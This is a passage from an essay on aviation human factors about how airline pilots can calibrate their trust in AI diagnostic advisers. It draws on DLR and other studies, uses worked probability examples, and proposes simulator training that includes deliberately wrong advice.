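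The line about propeller speed and fuel flow shows which readings the diagnosis is based on, so a crew that knows one of those sensors has failed can discount the diagnosis at once. For weather and airport information, the display should also give the time of the report, as some pilots in the DLR study requested.

The confidence level is harder to get right, because pilots see too few emergencies to learn from experience what it means. If a pilot sees five in a career and the adviser is right in all five, its true accuracy could still be as low as 55%, since an adviser that poor would get all five right about one time in 20. For crews to be able to adjust their trust case by case, developers must first establish that advice marked "high confidence" is right as often as crews have been told, and they must do this separately for multiple failures.

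The torque reading is included because it could refute the diagnosis. Explanations tend to list evidence that fits the diagnosis, but that evidence often fits other diagnoses equally well. At Kegworth, the smell of burning was consistent with damage to either engine, whereas the left engine's vibration gauge indicated damage to the left one.

Checking a reading that could contradict a diagnosis can be much more useful than seeing another sign that supports it. Suppose a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. A supporting sign that appears in 95% of cases when the diagnosis is right, and 80% when it is wrong, raises that chance only to 64%. Suppose the pilot instead checks a reading that contradicts 90% of wrong diagnoses and only 2% of right ones. If the reading does not contradict the diagnosis, the chance rises from 60% to 94%. If it does, the chance falls to 3%. The reading has to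 come from a sensor the adviser has not already used, and the pilot has to look at it before moving a switch.

### What can wait

Pilots can learn most of the rest on the ground. Training should explain which faults the adviser can recognise, which sensors it depends on, how it calculates confidence and what kinds of mistake it made in testing. In the DLR study, only six of the 18 pilots wanted the display to show why it had classed a message as information, a notification or a warning. Eight did not, and four were unsure. Ternus recommended putting that explanation in the manual.

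A full account of the AI adviser's reasoning is most useful after the flight. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct reliably what an AI system showed the crew at any moment. The same record would help pilots if the airline added what its mechanics found when they inspected the aircraft. Without those findings, a crew that followed the advice and landed safely may think the adviser's diagnosis was correct when it was wrong but the error made no difference.

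### What everyday use teaches

Sixteen of the 18 pilots in the DLR study wanted to use the system regularly. Nine in the diversion study said that continuous support helped them get to know the assistant and follow the situation around them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, DLR's LOKI project also concluded that trust develops gradually, with the help of clear explanations, training and step-by-step introduction.

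Pilots who use a system every day learn where to find things, which saves time in an emergency. They can also plan ahead with it. Of the 16 pilots in the diversion study who could use the assistant in normal flight, at least eight had a plan ready when a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic. Planning ahead helped less when events differed from what pilots had prepared for. Only two were seen using a prepared plan after the engine failure, because the aircraft had flown on while the pilots dealt with the engine. Two were seen using one when Hamburg closed, since most had prepared for an urgent landing and now had an hour to choose. These counts come from what pilots said aloud, so the true numbers may be higher.

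An adviser's success in everyday use is much weaker evidence that it will be right in an emergency than that it will be right in everyday use. A pilot who has seen 200 correct weather warnings has good reason to think that fewer than about 1.5% of such warnings are wrong. Those warnings are no evidence of how well the same system diagnoses three failures at once, but the pilot may trust both functions equally because they share a screen and a name.

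Zhang and colleagues established the pilots' initial trust in a similar way. They put a sound recommendation first, reasoning that a real system would perform well in most situations. Before the assistant made its poor recommendation of Hanover, the pilots had seen two recommendations that nearly all of them agreed with. Every pilot saw the scenarios in the same order, so the study cannot show how much the earlier recommendations influenced those who accepted Hanover.

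Daily use can also destroy trust that the adviser deserves. The DLR prototype told pilots about air taxis operating far below them, and most of the pilots suggested leaving such messages out. One pilot said that after a "good experience three times", "you think the system is very good", but that two bad experiences would make him question it all the more. A few useless messages about traffic or weather could lead a crew to dismiss a correct diagnosis months later. An airline could reduce both problems by telling pilots how accurate each function is and having them practise the emergency functions separately in the simulator.

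### Practising with wrong advice

Simulator sessions could include AI advice that the instructors know is wrong. Pilots would see the system fail, which they might never see otherwise, and would practise looking for the instrument reading that refutes a diagnosis. Telling pilots about the danger is apparently not enough, since Skitka's warnings about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other.

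Parasuraman and Manzey's review discusses a laboratory experiment with a simulated industrial process, in which some trainees experienced rare failures of an automated diagnostic aid. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than other trainees did, though still not completely. In the diversion study, airline pilots received a poor recommendation as a test, but it came in the last scenario, so researchers could not see whether the experience made them more careful on later flights.

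A trial with airline crews would need to train one group with advice that was always right and another with advice that was sometimes wrong. Both groups would then face new emergencies, some with good advice and some with bad. The trial would need to measure how often crews rejected good advice as well as bad, because training could make pilots suspicious of everything.

Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time, and crews who reject its advice are right 70% of the time on their own. The table compares three possible outcomes.

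| Crews | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 75% | 90.4% |
| After training that makes them check | 90% | 40% | 91.5% |
| After training that makes them suspicious | 70% | 20% | 87.5% |

The suspicious crews catch the most bad advice but make the worst decisions overall. Instructors would therefore have to tell pilots that the adviser fails far more often in the simulator than in service, and give crews enough good advice to practise accepting it.
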